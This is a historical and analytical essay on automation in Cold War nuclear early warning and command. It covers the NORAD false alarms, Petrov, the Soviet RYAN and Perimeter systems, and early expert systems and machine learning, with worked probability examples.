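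Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip, and laboratory tests ruled out tarnish on its pins as the cause of its failure. But Brown reported in July that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

### What the Senate and GAO found

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. People had correctly judged that the information produced by the electronics was false. They also found "an air of confusion" at the command posts after the officers had made that judgment, and asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack just after a burst of errors. Brown similarly told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead anyone to ignore a real one.

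NORAD first switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. The command posts also kept voice lines open so they could compare their screens immediately. NORAD then replaced the blank attack warnings with ordinary test messages that had no space for a missile count. New programs compared each outgoing message with the data used to create it, and NORAD installed a screen showing what it was sending. It also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short number from the whole message and the receiver repeats the calculation to detect changes made in transit. Borning later pointed out that such error checks were standard, and that the 1980 messages had none.

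SAC also began requiring its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. The Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test facility in Colorado Springs to keep test data off the live system. The facility began operating in September 1980, ten months after the alarm that had shown the need for it.

GAO attributed the failures to procedural errors and insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. Chips will occasionally fail in any large system, but a better message design could have prevented a failed chip from producing a report of 2,000 missiles. GAO considered the November and June alarms preventable, but not every kind of false alert. In March 1980, for example, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the warning system, working from incomplete data, could not rule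 out that one was headed for the United States.

The senators' two major concerns were procurement and management. They said federal purchasing rules, which treated warning computers like payroll computers, made obsolescence inevitable, and they wanted NORAD exempted. But GAO found no link between those rules and the failures, and instead repeated its earlier criticism of divided management and the standard military computers. The senators also wanted a single commander to run the warning equipment, and wanted the job of judging whether an attack was under way kept separate from that of responding to it.

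After the repairs, testimony in GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (September 1985) stated that false events "have not stopped" and that NORAD's computers still did not process data the same way as other commands' computers.

### Petrov and the Soviet satellite alarm

On 26 September 1983 a different kind of error occurred at the control centre for the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites, when its computer reported the launch of one American missile, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty, and many accounts, including Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), credit him with not passing on the warning as an attack.

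Petrov later said he reported a false alarm to his superiors because he expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, had doubts about such a new system, and had no confirmation from ground radars. He decided within minutes but could not be certain until the missiles' expected arrival time had passed. There is no public evidence that Soviet nuclear forces went on alert.

The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds at an angle that made it look like missile exhaust to the satellite's sensor. If so, the Soviet alarm had more in common with the one set off by the rising moon at Thule in 1960 than with the NORAD failures. Stray test data and a failed chip caused the NORAD failures, whereas the Soviet system applied its rules to an input that its designers had not allowed for.

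The evidence for Soviet false alarms is much weaker than for the American ones, because it depends largely on what participants said years later. The Soviet government published nothing like the Senate report. Borning, writing in 1987, could not find out whether Soviet warning systems had ever failed in this way, and the Petrov alarm became widely known only in the 1990s.

### How likely is an alarm to be real?

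Petrov based his judgement partly on what kind of attack was plausible, which no sensor can measure. The likelihood of an attack on an ordinary day matters even more. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. In a million days, or about 2,700 years, there would be one attack and about 1,000 false alarms. Bayes' rule gives the chance that any one alarm is real:

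$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99 \times 10^{-6}}{0.99 \times 10^{-6} + 0.001 \times (1-10^{-6})} \approx 0.00099$$

That is about once in 1,000 times, even though the sensor gives the right answer on 99.9 per cent of days.

Now add a second sensor with the same rates, and suppose that its errors are independent of the first sensor's. Both detect an attack with probability $0.99^2 \approx 0.98$. Both give a false alarm on the same day with probability $0.001^2$, or one in a million. If both sound the alarm, the chance that the attack is real is

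$$\frac{0.98 \times 10^{-6}}{0.98 \times 10^{-6} + 10^{-6}} \approx 0.49$$

or about one in two. This is the case for checking satellites against radar, or dual phenomenology. It has a small cost, since requiring both sensors to agree means missing about 2 per cent of attacks rather than 1 per cent.

The improvement depends on the two sensors failing independently. Suppose instead that some of their false alarms come from a component that both channels use, so that one fault produces both reports. Each sensor still gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, but the value of their agreement falls quickly:

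| Share of each sensor's false alarms caused by a shared fault | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | about 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 12 |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 100 |
| All | about 1 in 1,000 |

If the shared component causes every false alarm, the second sensor adds almost no protection against them. Even if the component causes only one in 100, most of the second sensor's benefit is lost.

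On 3 June 1980, SAC's screen showed submarine-launched missiles and then intercontinental missiles, apparently detected by BMEWS. The same multiplexer had produced both reports, though an officer could have taken them as separate evidence. SAC could check the first report against data it received directly from the satellites and the coastal submarine-warning radar. It received BMEWS data only through NORAD, so to check the second report it had to rely on the satellites, which should have detected the launches, and on a telephone call to NORAD.

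The actual false-alarm rate was also higher than the illustrative one. Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, about one every 137 days, and none concerned an attack. At that rate, about one such alarm in 7,400 would be real, given the same one-in-a-million chance of attack. Duty officers also held 78 lower-level conferences in 1979 to evaluate possible threats.

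The chance of an attack varies, though. If it rose to one in 1,000 on a day of severe crisis, the original single sensor's alarm would be real about half the time, and an officer would be right to take it more seriously than on a quiet day. But a chip that failed that day would produce the same display, and the officer would have more reason to believe the false alarm.

### Borning's argument and the reply

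Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, argued that there was considerable doubt whether anyone could make a launch-on-warning system reliable enough for a country to rely on it responsibly. He held that the standard had to be higher than for any other computer system because the possible harm was greater. He agreed that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 had not brought the United States close to firing its missiles, and he did not try to prove that a disastrous failure would happen.

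Borning's central point was that tests against a specification can't reveal what the specification omits, such as the moon at Thule. A long period of real use normally exposes such omissions, but nobody could test the American and Soviet warning systems with both sides on high alert, and the highest American warning conference had never met. Backup equipment protects against the failure of single parts, but engineers can't be sure they have found every dependence between the parts, and the backups introduce new faults. Borning also cites an estimate that between 20 and 50 per cent of software fixes introduce a new error.

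He also worried that each superpower might react to the other's precautions. On 3 June about 100 B-52 crews received orders to start their engines, and Soviet forces could have seen some of this activity. Pentagon officials said they had detected no Soviet response, but an assistant defence secretary said he would "duck" reporters' question about the danger of escalating alerts.

Unrelated errors can also appear to confirm one another. During the Suez crisis in November 1956, US commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet on the move. Together these looked like preparations for war, but the jets were swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had suffered a mechanical failure and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

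The physicist Richard Garwin had proposed a way to reduce the risk of launch on warning. If several infrared satellites indicated an attack, the United States would launch about 50 unarmed missiles and arm them in flight by coded command. Garwin calculated that the chance that random noise would match the code was negligible. Borning accepted the calculation but thought it addressed the wrong danger. The proposal dropped the requirement for a second kind of sensor, and the Soviet Union might respond to the approaching missiles without knowing that they were unarmed.

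The counterargument to Borning is that procedures and people caught every error. Brown made this case to Carter after the first alarm, writing that the system corrects errors before they "cascade in a dangerous way". The available record supports him. Officers at several command posts independently rejected the false data, nobody took an irreversible step, and a launch would have required several more stages, including a decision by the president. Starting bomber engines was a precaution that SAC could easily reverse. Borning himself gave human judgement much of the credit for catching the errors.

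People disagree about whether the safeguards that worked in 1979 and 1980 would work in worse conditions. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officers might have gone further if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, wrote in November 1979 that he was disturbed by the complacency about false alerts. Launch on warning would also leave less time for checks and increase the risk of automation bias.

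The American errors were also fairly easy to recognise. In June 1980 the missile counts changed at random, differed from one command post to the next, and included 220 missiles that had supposedly already hit the United States. A fault that showed a consistent and plausible attack on every screen during a confrontation with Moscow would have been much harder to dismiss.

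## 1979 to 1991: Soviet systems for predicting attack and automating retaliation

The warning computers of the 1970s and early 1980s reported missiles that sensors had supposedly already detected. In the same years, the Soviet Union worked on two systems meant to do more. Under a programme called RYAN, the KGB, its security and intelligence service, wanted a computer to help warn of an American attack before it began. Soviet engineers also built Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", to send launch orders even if an attack had killed the country's leaders.

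Both reflected the fear of a decapitating strike, which would destroy the leadership before it could order retaliation. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board declassified in 2015, describes that fear in detail. The board thought that probably no more than three Soviet leaders could authorise nuclear use, and that they might have ten minutes at most to confer and decide. Without their unlocking codes, the missiles would probably have stayed in their silos.

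New satellites and radars had raised the Soviet warning time for missiles from the United States to about 30 minutes by 1983. But the Soviets calculated that the American Pershing II missiles that reached West Germany late that year could hit Moscow with about eight minutes' warning. The missiles could not actually reach Moscow, but Warsaw Pact sources overstated their range by 700 km. Soviet leaders were also old and ill, and three general secretaries died between November 1982 and March 1985.

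### A score for the balance of power

RYAN is a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack". According to the Advisory Board, the KGB developed the computer model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. It contained 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists believed had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

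The program reduced all this to a single number, Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The KGB's specialists thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, though they preferred 70. They would consider it dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, reportedly received the results every month.

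The score measured relative strength and included no direct evidence that anyone was preparing to attack. To infer the risk of attack from it, KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. This assumption was doubtful, because the United States had held a much larger nuclear lead in the 1950s without attacking. The analysts also had no record of past nuclear wars against which to test the threshold of 40.

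The model's actual formula is not public, but a weighted average of two factors shows how much such a score depends on the people who choose the weights. Suppose Soviet military power is 80 per cent of the American level and Soviet economic power is 30 per cent. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the score is

$$S = 0.3 \times 80 + 0.7 \times 30 = 45$$

Changing the weights to 0.2 and 0.8 lowers the score to 40, the danger level, and equal weights raise it to 55, although Soviet strength has not changed. Because American power always counted as 100, an American build-up would lower the score even if Soviet power stayed the same. American growth of 12.5 per cent would lower it from 45 to 40.

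The model was a rule-based system and, as with the radar at Thule in 1960, correct calculations did not guarantee a correct conclusion.

It is unclear what the Soviet Union would have done if the number had reached 40. The declassified review contains a claim, with its source blacked out, that it would have struck first within a few weeks. But the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model, which apparently had no link to military operational plans. The Board still suspected that the leaders took the number seriously, because nearly all of them had trained as engineers.

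### Agents who had to report what they doubted

RYAN officers also searched for visible preparations for an attack. In May 1981 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, told a conference of its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war, and made warning of an attack their top priority. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's collection of documents and essays, recounts that in February 1983 headquarters sent its London station a standing assignment with seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers were to find out, for example, how much blood the blood banks held and where officials might take shelter. They had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. The KGB believed that seven to ten days would pass between a preliminary NATO decision to attack and the attack itself, so officers should have had time to see preparations.

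A later catalogue survives in the files of the Stasi, East Germany's security service. It lists 292 indicators in five groups: political, military, intelligence, civil defence and economic. They include the White House car park and the treatment of important documents at the US National Archives. In 1986 the Stasi reported that it could cover 226 of them, to varying degrees.

The political officers in London who worked on RYAN did not believe that an attack was near, but the rules required them to pass on alarming information. In March 1984 the station sent Moscow a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". Headquarters singled out another report, on a local campaign for blood donors, as especially interesting. KGB field reports did not normally name their specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could not easily tell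 whether information came from a newspaper or a well-placed spy. The Advisory Board described a cycle in which worried leaders demanded more reports, which worried them further.

Bayes' rule shows how much this can distort a calculation. Suppose a careful agent reports a warning sign nine times in ten when an attack is coming and one time in ten when it isn't. Each report multiplies the odds of an attack by 9, and three independent reports multiply them by 729. An agent under orders to send anything alarming might report nine times in ten before an attack and eight times in ten otherwise. Each of these reports multiplies the odds by only 1.125, and three independent ones by about 1.4. A program that gave the second agent's reports the same weight as the first's would overstate the strength of three such reports by a factor of about 500. Adding more indicators or a faster computer would not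 correct the error.

The indicators could also have missed a real attack. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) summarises talks between Wolf's East German intelligence service and Lev Shapkin, a KGB general. Shapkin pointed out that about a third of the West's nuclear forces stood permanently at high readiness. A surprise attack might therefore need few of the preparations on the list of indicators. He wanted to cut the list to the indispensable indicators, and preferred to obtain documents on the political decision to attack.

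### How much of RYAN was working in 1983

In November 1983 Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert during Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), a study of automated nuclear threats, says that bias in the RYAN program contributed to the scare. The evidence for this is weak, because the cruise missile and blood donor reports reached Moscow months after the exercise. However, two London officers had already complained in 1983 that the station was sending alarmist material.

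*¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* (Colom Piella, 2024) uses the Stasi files to argue that RYAN was still a project in 1983 and may never have worked fully. That October, a month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence said that his staff had compiled seven binders of indicators but had not yet decided how to select or weight them, or where to process the data. According to Wolf's note, the KGB created a division to run RYAN only in July 1984, with 50 of the 300 posts set aside for the programme. Shapkin warned that, in Soviet experience, computer projects might never be carried out unless their mathematics, software and compatibility had all been settled.

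This is hard to reconcile with a model that had supposedly been running since 1979. Colom Piella suggests there were two systems, one that calculated the balance of power, possibly at the Ministry of Defence, and another that was supposed to process RYAN's indicators. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, may have confused the two, and American analysts may have repeated his mistake. The German files can't confirm this. But Benjamin Fischer, in his essay for Schaefer and colleagues, found no sign that the KGB or the Stasi had given the indicators numerical weights, and he found no known total that would have signalled an attack. His findings fit two systems better than one with 40,000 weighted elements.

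If there were two systems, the balance-of-power score could have been reaching the Politburo in 1983 while the indicator system was still unfinished. Neither system would show that Soviet leaders expected an attack that November. In 1981, Andropov had privately told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. The Soviet alert during Able Archer still lacks a satisfactory explanation, though Colom Piella is probably right that RYAN's computer didn't cause it.

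RYAN continued after the tension that had produced it eased, until Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, cancelled it in November 1991. He said it had been reduced to regular reports that nobody intended to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days.

### Perimeter, step by step

Perimeter was designed for a war in which warning had come too late. Public knowledge of it comes largely from former Soviet officers and from the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*. One of the officers, Valery Yarynich, was a colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, which relays a magazine interview with him, dates the start of Perimeter's operation to 1985.

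Schwartz and Horowitz describe the sensors and the transfer of authority, and Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes Hoffman on the activation, the crew and the rockets. Together they give this sequence:

1. Leaders who fear that an attack is under way activate the system, which gives advance permission to launch.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors register nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
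3. The system checks whether its communications link to the leadership still works.
4. If there have been explosions and the link is dead, authority to launch passes to duty officers in a hardened bunker deep underground.
5. The officers can then launch command rockets, which carry transmitters and broadcast a launch order to the nuclear missiles in their silos.

A few fixed rules are enough to combine the sensor readings with the state of the communications link, so Perimeter doesn't need artificial intelligence. It requires evidence of actual explosions, so it isn't a launch-on-warning system either. A false satellite alarm like the one in September 1983 might have led Soviet leaders to activate Perimeter, but it couldn't have met the system's conditions for a launch.

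According to accounts based on participants, the version of Perimeter that entered service left the last step to the crew. These accounts don't support the common popular claim that Perimeter, once switched on, can fire the whole arsenal by itself. It is harder to say how much of a check the crew provided. The officers would have been cut off from their superiors and would have had little evidence beyond the system's own readings. If their instructions were to launch whenever the conditions were met, they were in the loop mainly to carry out the order.

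American intelligence may not have understood the arrangement at the time. In 1990 the Advisory Board reported no evidence that authority to release nuclear weapons had passed to the General Staff or the commanders of the nuclear forces. Perimeter became public knowledge only in 1993.

Perimeter's present state is uncertain. Viktor Yesin, a retired Russian general, has said that the system is functioning and has been improved, but Warrior Maven notes that it is unclear what he meant by either word. The original command rockets were modified SS-17s, a 1970s missile, so a working system would probably need newer ones. Yesin's remark also does not establish whether Russia keeps Perimeter switched on in peacetime or whether a crew must still act.

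### The case for automated retaliation

If retaliation will follow even when the leaders are dead, killing them gains an attacker much less. Assured retaliation also lets a leader who has just received an uncertain warning activate the system and wait for proof, when waiting might otherwise mean losing the chance to respond.

A simple model of the decision makes the argument more precise. Let $p$ be the probability that the warning is real, and $d$ the probability that a real attack would prevent retaliation if the leader waits. Let $R$ be the value the leader places on being able to retaliate, and $C$ the cost of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Firing early looks better than waiting when $p\,d\,R > (1-p)\,C$, which means when $p$ exceeds

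$$p^* = \frac{C}{C + dR}$$

Suppose the leader gives $R$ and $C$ equal weight. If waiting carries a 90 per cent chance of losing the ability to retaliate, the leader would fire once 53 per cent confident that the warning was correct. If a system like Perimeter cuts that chance to 10 per cent, the leader would need to be 91 per cent confident. The model leaves out other reasons for firing early, such as destroying missiles that the enemy has not yet launched.

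The benefit depends on who knows about the system. Even while Perimeter was secret, it could have calmed Soviet leaders, who knew about it. But it could hardly have deterred an American decapitating strike if American leaders did not know it existed.

### Objections

Perimeter's two physical conditions are not independent, because a single nuclear explosion in Moscow could both trigger the sensors and cut the link to the leadership. The explosion could come from an American missile, an accident or a terrorist bomb, and seismic and pressure sensors can't identify who caused it. The requirement for prior activation reduces this risk on an ordinary day, but not in a crisis when the system is already on. Nobody can test Perimeter under the conditions it was built for, which is the same problem Borning raised about launch on warning.

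An attacker could also try to break into the system, either to trigger a war between two enemies or to prevent retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which officers, officials and academics could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command network. Many did so, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that had the exploit launched a nuclear attack. A system that made retaliation seem certain could therefore become an attractive target, and its owner might not know that someone had disabled it.

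Instead of automating retaliation, a state can protect against decapitation by delegating launch authority to other people, as US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did in various circumstances. People can notice that a situation doesn't resemble the one their instructions assumed, though an officer might also launch without good reason. Automation would remove that risk but add the chance of a technical fault.

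### An American "Dead Hand" and automated threats

In August 2019, Lowther and McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the American command system dated from a time when Soviet missiles would have launched from deep inside Soviet territory, leaving the United States enough time to react. According to Field's *Strangelove redux* (2019), they blamed hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and weaponised artificial intelligence for shortening that time. They concluded that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

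O'Brien (2019) replied within weeks, in *Whither Skynet?*, that the idea should not be revived. Others who favour more AI in nuclear forces also do not support it. Cox and Williams, quoted by Schwartz and Horowitz, see benefits in using AI for many supporting tasks but want accountable people to decide on targeting and the use of nuclear weapons. The US government has since taken this position publicly.

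The comparison with Perimeter is also weaker than the title suggests. Shorter flight times mainly threaten a president's ability to decide before the missiles land. An automated system could solve that problem by acting on warning data, but it would be exposed to the kinds of error that caused the false alarms of 1979 to 1983. If it waited for explosions, as Perimeter did, it would avoid most of those errors but would not give the president more time. American submarines would survive a surprise attack in any case, so the remaining problem is getting a valid order to them.

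Schwartz and Horowitz studied a more aggressive use of automation, in which a leader hands a machine the decision to carry out a nuclear threat. Nuclear threats are often hard to believe, because carrying one out against another nuclear power would invite devastating retaliation. If a machine makes the decision, the leader no longer has to be willing to make it, much as a driver in a game of chicken could throw the steering wheel out of the car.

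They tested the idea in survey experiments with British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia and a randomly assigned Russian threat against countries that might help the Estonians. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than ambiguous ones and made people more willing to give in. All three studies produced some evidence that automated threats had a further advantage over explicit threats that humans would carry out, but the evidence was inconsistent.

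Automated threats could also backfire. Compared with ambiguous threats, they made the public see Russia as more dangerous, support more military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament. The public also thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, though the members of Parliament did not.

These answers concern a hypothetical crisis, and a real government would first have to be convinced that the system existed and was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building one. Their finding does suggest a conflict with the defensive case for Perimeter, in which a human crew is a useful safeguard. A crew that might refuse to launch makes an automated threat less believable, so a government that wanted to use the system for coercion would have a reason to remove the crew.

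## 1983 to 2011: expert systems and early machine learning

Perimeter needed only a handful of fixed rules. While Soviet engineers were building it, American researchers were writing expert systems with hundreds or thousands of rules, hoping that a computer could copy an experienced officer's judgement in addition to doing arithmetic. *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan from the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), called recent advances in expert systems perhaps the "most stunning" in computing.

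### How an expert system chains rules

An expert system keeps its rules in a knowledge base. A separate program, the inference engine, compares the rules with the known facts. When all of a rule's conditions are true, the engine adds the rule's conclusion to the facts, where it may satisfy the conditions of another rule. Here is an invented example for attack assessment:

1. **Launch rule:** if a hot spot moves steadily for three scans, and it started within 20 km of a known missile field, it is a probable launch.
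2. **Missile rule:** if a radar track matches a probable launch, the object is a confirmed missile.
3. **Attack rule:** if there are at least five confirmed missiles, and most of them are heading for bomber bases or missile silos, an attack on nuclear forces is under way.

Suppose a satellite detects 12 moving hot spots near a missile field. The launch rule applies to all 12. Radar finds matching tracks for nine of them, so the missile rule adds nine confirmed missiles to the facts. Seven of these are heading for bomber bases, which is enough to trigger the attack rule. The engine has inferred an attack from the hot spots by chaining the three rules. An officer who doubts the conclusion can ask for the chain and see that it depends on seven predicted impact points.

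DARPA contrasted this openness with conventional "black boxes", whose workings users could not see. It also expected people to be able to change the rules quickly, and described a recent conflict to show why that mattered. One side had a radar that tracked aircraft automatically, and the other, which owned the same model, found a way to defeat it. Its aircraft approached in groups of four and split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The solution was logically simple, but the forces in the field could not program it. Engineers at home took several days to recreate the situation, write and test a fix, and fly the new software out.

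An expert system would have made the new rule easier to write, but nobody would have known to write it until the four tracks were lost. Falcone (2019) writes in *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture* that a program that acts on condition-action rules is limited to its designers' imaginations. In the example above, the launch rule doesn't apply to a missile fired from a submarine or a truck, because the missile doesn't start near a known missile field. The missile and attack rules therefore never receive the facts they need, and the screen looks the same as if nothing had been launched. Borning warned in 1987 that computer systems, including those using artificial intelligence, typically give no indication that they have exceeded their limits.

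Fixing such gaps makes a rule base hard to maintain. Suppose an engineer adds a rule that any launch from a site with a missile test announced for that day is a test. If a real attack begins from that site on that day, the new rule will contradict the attack rule, so someone has to decide in advance which takes priority. Any new rule may conflict with any existing one. A set of $n$ rules contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so three rules have three pairs to check and 1,000 rules have 499,500. Some conflicts appear only when three or more rules combine. The specialists who supplied the rules also eventually retire, and nobody may remember why an old exception was added.

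### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA expected its Strategic Computing programme to cost about $600 million in its first five years. The plan set aside $50 million for 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986, and left the later amounts open. The programme began with three demonstrations: a driverless land vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles around an aircraft carrier. DARPA chose tasks difficult enough to "pull" research on vision, speech, expert systems, parallel computers and microchips. Most of the money went to that research and its tools, and only $48 million of the first $295 million, or about 16 per cent, went to military applications.

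Despite its name, the programme initially had little to do with strategic (nuclear) forces. The plan did mention defence against nuclear missiles as an extreme case, requiring such fast reactions that people would probably rely almost completely on automation. It also noted commanders' concern about autonomous systems in the transition from peace to war, when the rules of engagement may change quickly. Borning thought the software for President Reagan's proposed missile defence would be the most complex ever built, and as hard to test realistically as launch on warning.

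The programme soon had less money than planned. *Strategic Computing*, a history of the programme (Roland, 2002), reports that DARPA spent $62.9 million on it in 1985. A significant part of the reduction came from moving research on gallium arsenide chips to the missile defence organisation. Congress then passed a strict law to reduce the federal deficit, and between January and July 1986 the year's budget for new computer architectures fell from $40.2 million to $24.9 million. DARPA largely protected the prototypes but cut funding for software tools by more than half, and for work on algorithms and modelling the machines' performance by 84 per cent.

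Some of the demonstrations also went badly. Time described a $900,000 prototype of the driverless vehicle that mistook shadows for logs, wobbled as it approached gates and got confused at intersections. Its vision system alone would need a processor about ten times faster than the supercomputers of the day. The Air Force ended one contract for the pilot's assistant in 1990, after what a participant called "almost five years of failure interrupted by intermittent success". Jack Schwartz, who ran DARPA's computing office in the late 1980s, cut the funding for artificial intelligence.

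His successor, Barry Boehm, restored it but chose more limited projects. One, for analysing intelligence images, had the computer work with a human specialist, whereas an earlier project had tried to replace the specialist. The whole programme distributed about $1 billion over ten years.

DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative produced some useful systems. By the late 1980s the Navy was extensively using two expert systems from the battle-management project, one to assess what forces it required and the other to assess capabilities. The parallel computers also progressed much further than DARPA had expected. In a 2018 RAND Corporation paper, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War*, Geist and Lohn say that neither rule-based AI nor neural networks worked particularly well outside the laboratory in the twentieth century. That seems slightly too harsh given the Navy's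 experience, and the Army's with logistics-planning software in 1990.

### DART and the Gulf War

The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) helped military staff plan the transport for large deployments. Staff had to work out which ships and aircraft were available, how to load and route them, and where delays would occur. Before DART, they did most of this by hand, and planning a major move could take weeks. DART used expert systems to cut the time to hours and could produce several alternative plans. During Operation Desert Shield, the build-up before the 1991 Gulf War, the US military used it to move VII Corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf.

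Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) report in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* that DARPA claimed this one application had repaid 30 years of investment in AI. They qualify the claim with "allegedly" and give no calculation to support it.

The evidence that DART was useful is much better than the evidence that it repaid three decades of research. Savings in staff time could hardly have been enough to do so. If DART had saved 1,000 planners two weeks each, at $1,000 a week, the total would have been $2 million, compared with about $1 billion for Strategic Computing alone. Most of the benefit would have to come from using fewer ships and aircraft, or from getting the troops to the Gulf sooner. Those benefits may well have been large, but their value depends on what would have happened without DART, and DARPA had an interest in a high estimate.

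DART's success also doesn't show that an expert system could have assessed a nuclear attack. Planners using DART knew each ship's capacity, and they could inspect a schedule before anyone sailed and revise it if a ship broke down. Anyone assessing an attack has uncertain facts, only minutes to check them, and no way to recall a launched missile.

### Rapid retargeting and mobile missiles

DARPA funded a nuclear war planning project called the Survivable, Adaptive Planning Experiment (SAPE), which began in 1988 and had become part of the Strategic Computing programme by March 1990. Roland calls it the only project in the programme explicitly directed toward strategic conflict. SAPE aimed to cut the time needed to revise the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the US plan for nuclear war, from the usual 18 months to three days. It also aimed to cut the time for retargeting weapons from eight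 hours to three minutes, so that commanders could change targets during an enemy attack.

When planners change a target, they may also have to choose a suitable weapon and rearrange a bomber's route or the set of targets for a missile with several warheads. Software can speed up this work, but only if it has current information and a way to send out the result. Colonel Richard Lee Walker, an Air Force officer who studied nuclear targeting, feared that targeting theory had moved ahead of what the forces could do. He wanted better command and communications for rapid retargeting, and more reliable and detailed intelligence about the targets.

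According to Geist and Lohn, SAPE was meant more specifically to help the United States target the Soviet Union's mobile intercontinental missiles. Expert systems would turn reconnaissance data into targeting plans for B-2 bomber crews to carry out. SAPE would not have controlled any weapons itself.

Roland's book, which Geist and Lohn cite for this account, supports only part of it. The cited page confirms that SAPE existed and was for nuclear planning, but it does not mention mobile missiles, B-2s or expert systems. Those details may come from a 2012 work by Long and Green, which Geist and Lohn also cite.

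The account is plausible because mobile launchers are a good reason to want retargeting in three minutes. A launcher travelling at 50 km/h can be 400 km from its last known position after eight hours, but only 2.5 km away after three minutes. Faster planning would not have solved the whole problem, because the launcher could travel another 25 km during a missile's 30-minute flight. A bomber would take hours to arrive, so its crew would need fresh reports on the way or would have to find the launcher themselves.

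Neither account reports that SAPE met its goals or entered service, and Geist and Lohn say that the AI of the period struggled with such applications. SAPE is therefore best treated as an experiment. They argue that a working SAPE, together with the other systems planned around it, would have made it much harder for the Soviet arsenal to survive. Soviet leaders who expected to lose their mobile missiles would have had a reason to fire them early, so SAPE could have affected the risk of war without having any part in a launch order.

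Interest in faster planning continued after the Cold War. In *A New Nuclear Age*, Arkin (2003) used Defense Department documents to describe an eight-year, $200 million effort to expand and streamline nuclear war planning. That description could fit ordinary databases and scheduling programs as easily as expert systems. In *Weapon Systems Requirements Analysis Employing a Hybrid of Analytic Technologies*, a study of requirements for a warhead's fuze, Senglaub (1999) ranked simulated targets using rules that could be partly true, then repeatedly altered and selected candidate weapon assignments to find good ones.

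### Learning the weights from examples

Early machine learning systems got their weights from labelled examples instead of specialists. The KGB could not have set the weights in its RYAN model this way, because there were no past nuclear wars to learn from.

One of the oldest learning methods, the perceptron, is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose the task is to tell missiles from reflections using brightness $b$ and speed $v$, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The program calculates a score

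$$s = w_0 + w_b\,b + w_v\,v$$

and labels the object a missile if $s$ is greater than zero. All three weights start at zero. Whenever the program wrongly rejects a missile, it adds 1 to $w_0$ and the object's brightness and speed to the other two weights. Whenever it wrongly accepts a reflection, it subtracts the same amounts.

There are three training examples:

| Object | Brightness | Speed |
|---|---|---|
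| Missile | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Reflection | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Dim missile | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The score for the missile is zero, so the program rejects it, and the correction changes the weights to $w_0 = 1$, $w_b = 0.6$ and $w_v = 0.9$. The reflection then scores

$$1 + 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 1.63$$

This is also wrong, and subtracting the reflection's values leaves $w_0 = 0$, $w_b = -0.3$ and $w_v = 0.8$. With these weights the missile scores 0.54, the reflection −0.19 and the dim missile 0.55. All three answers are now correct, so training stops after two corrections.

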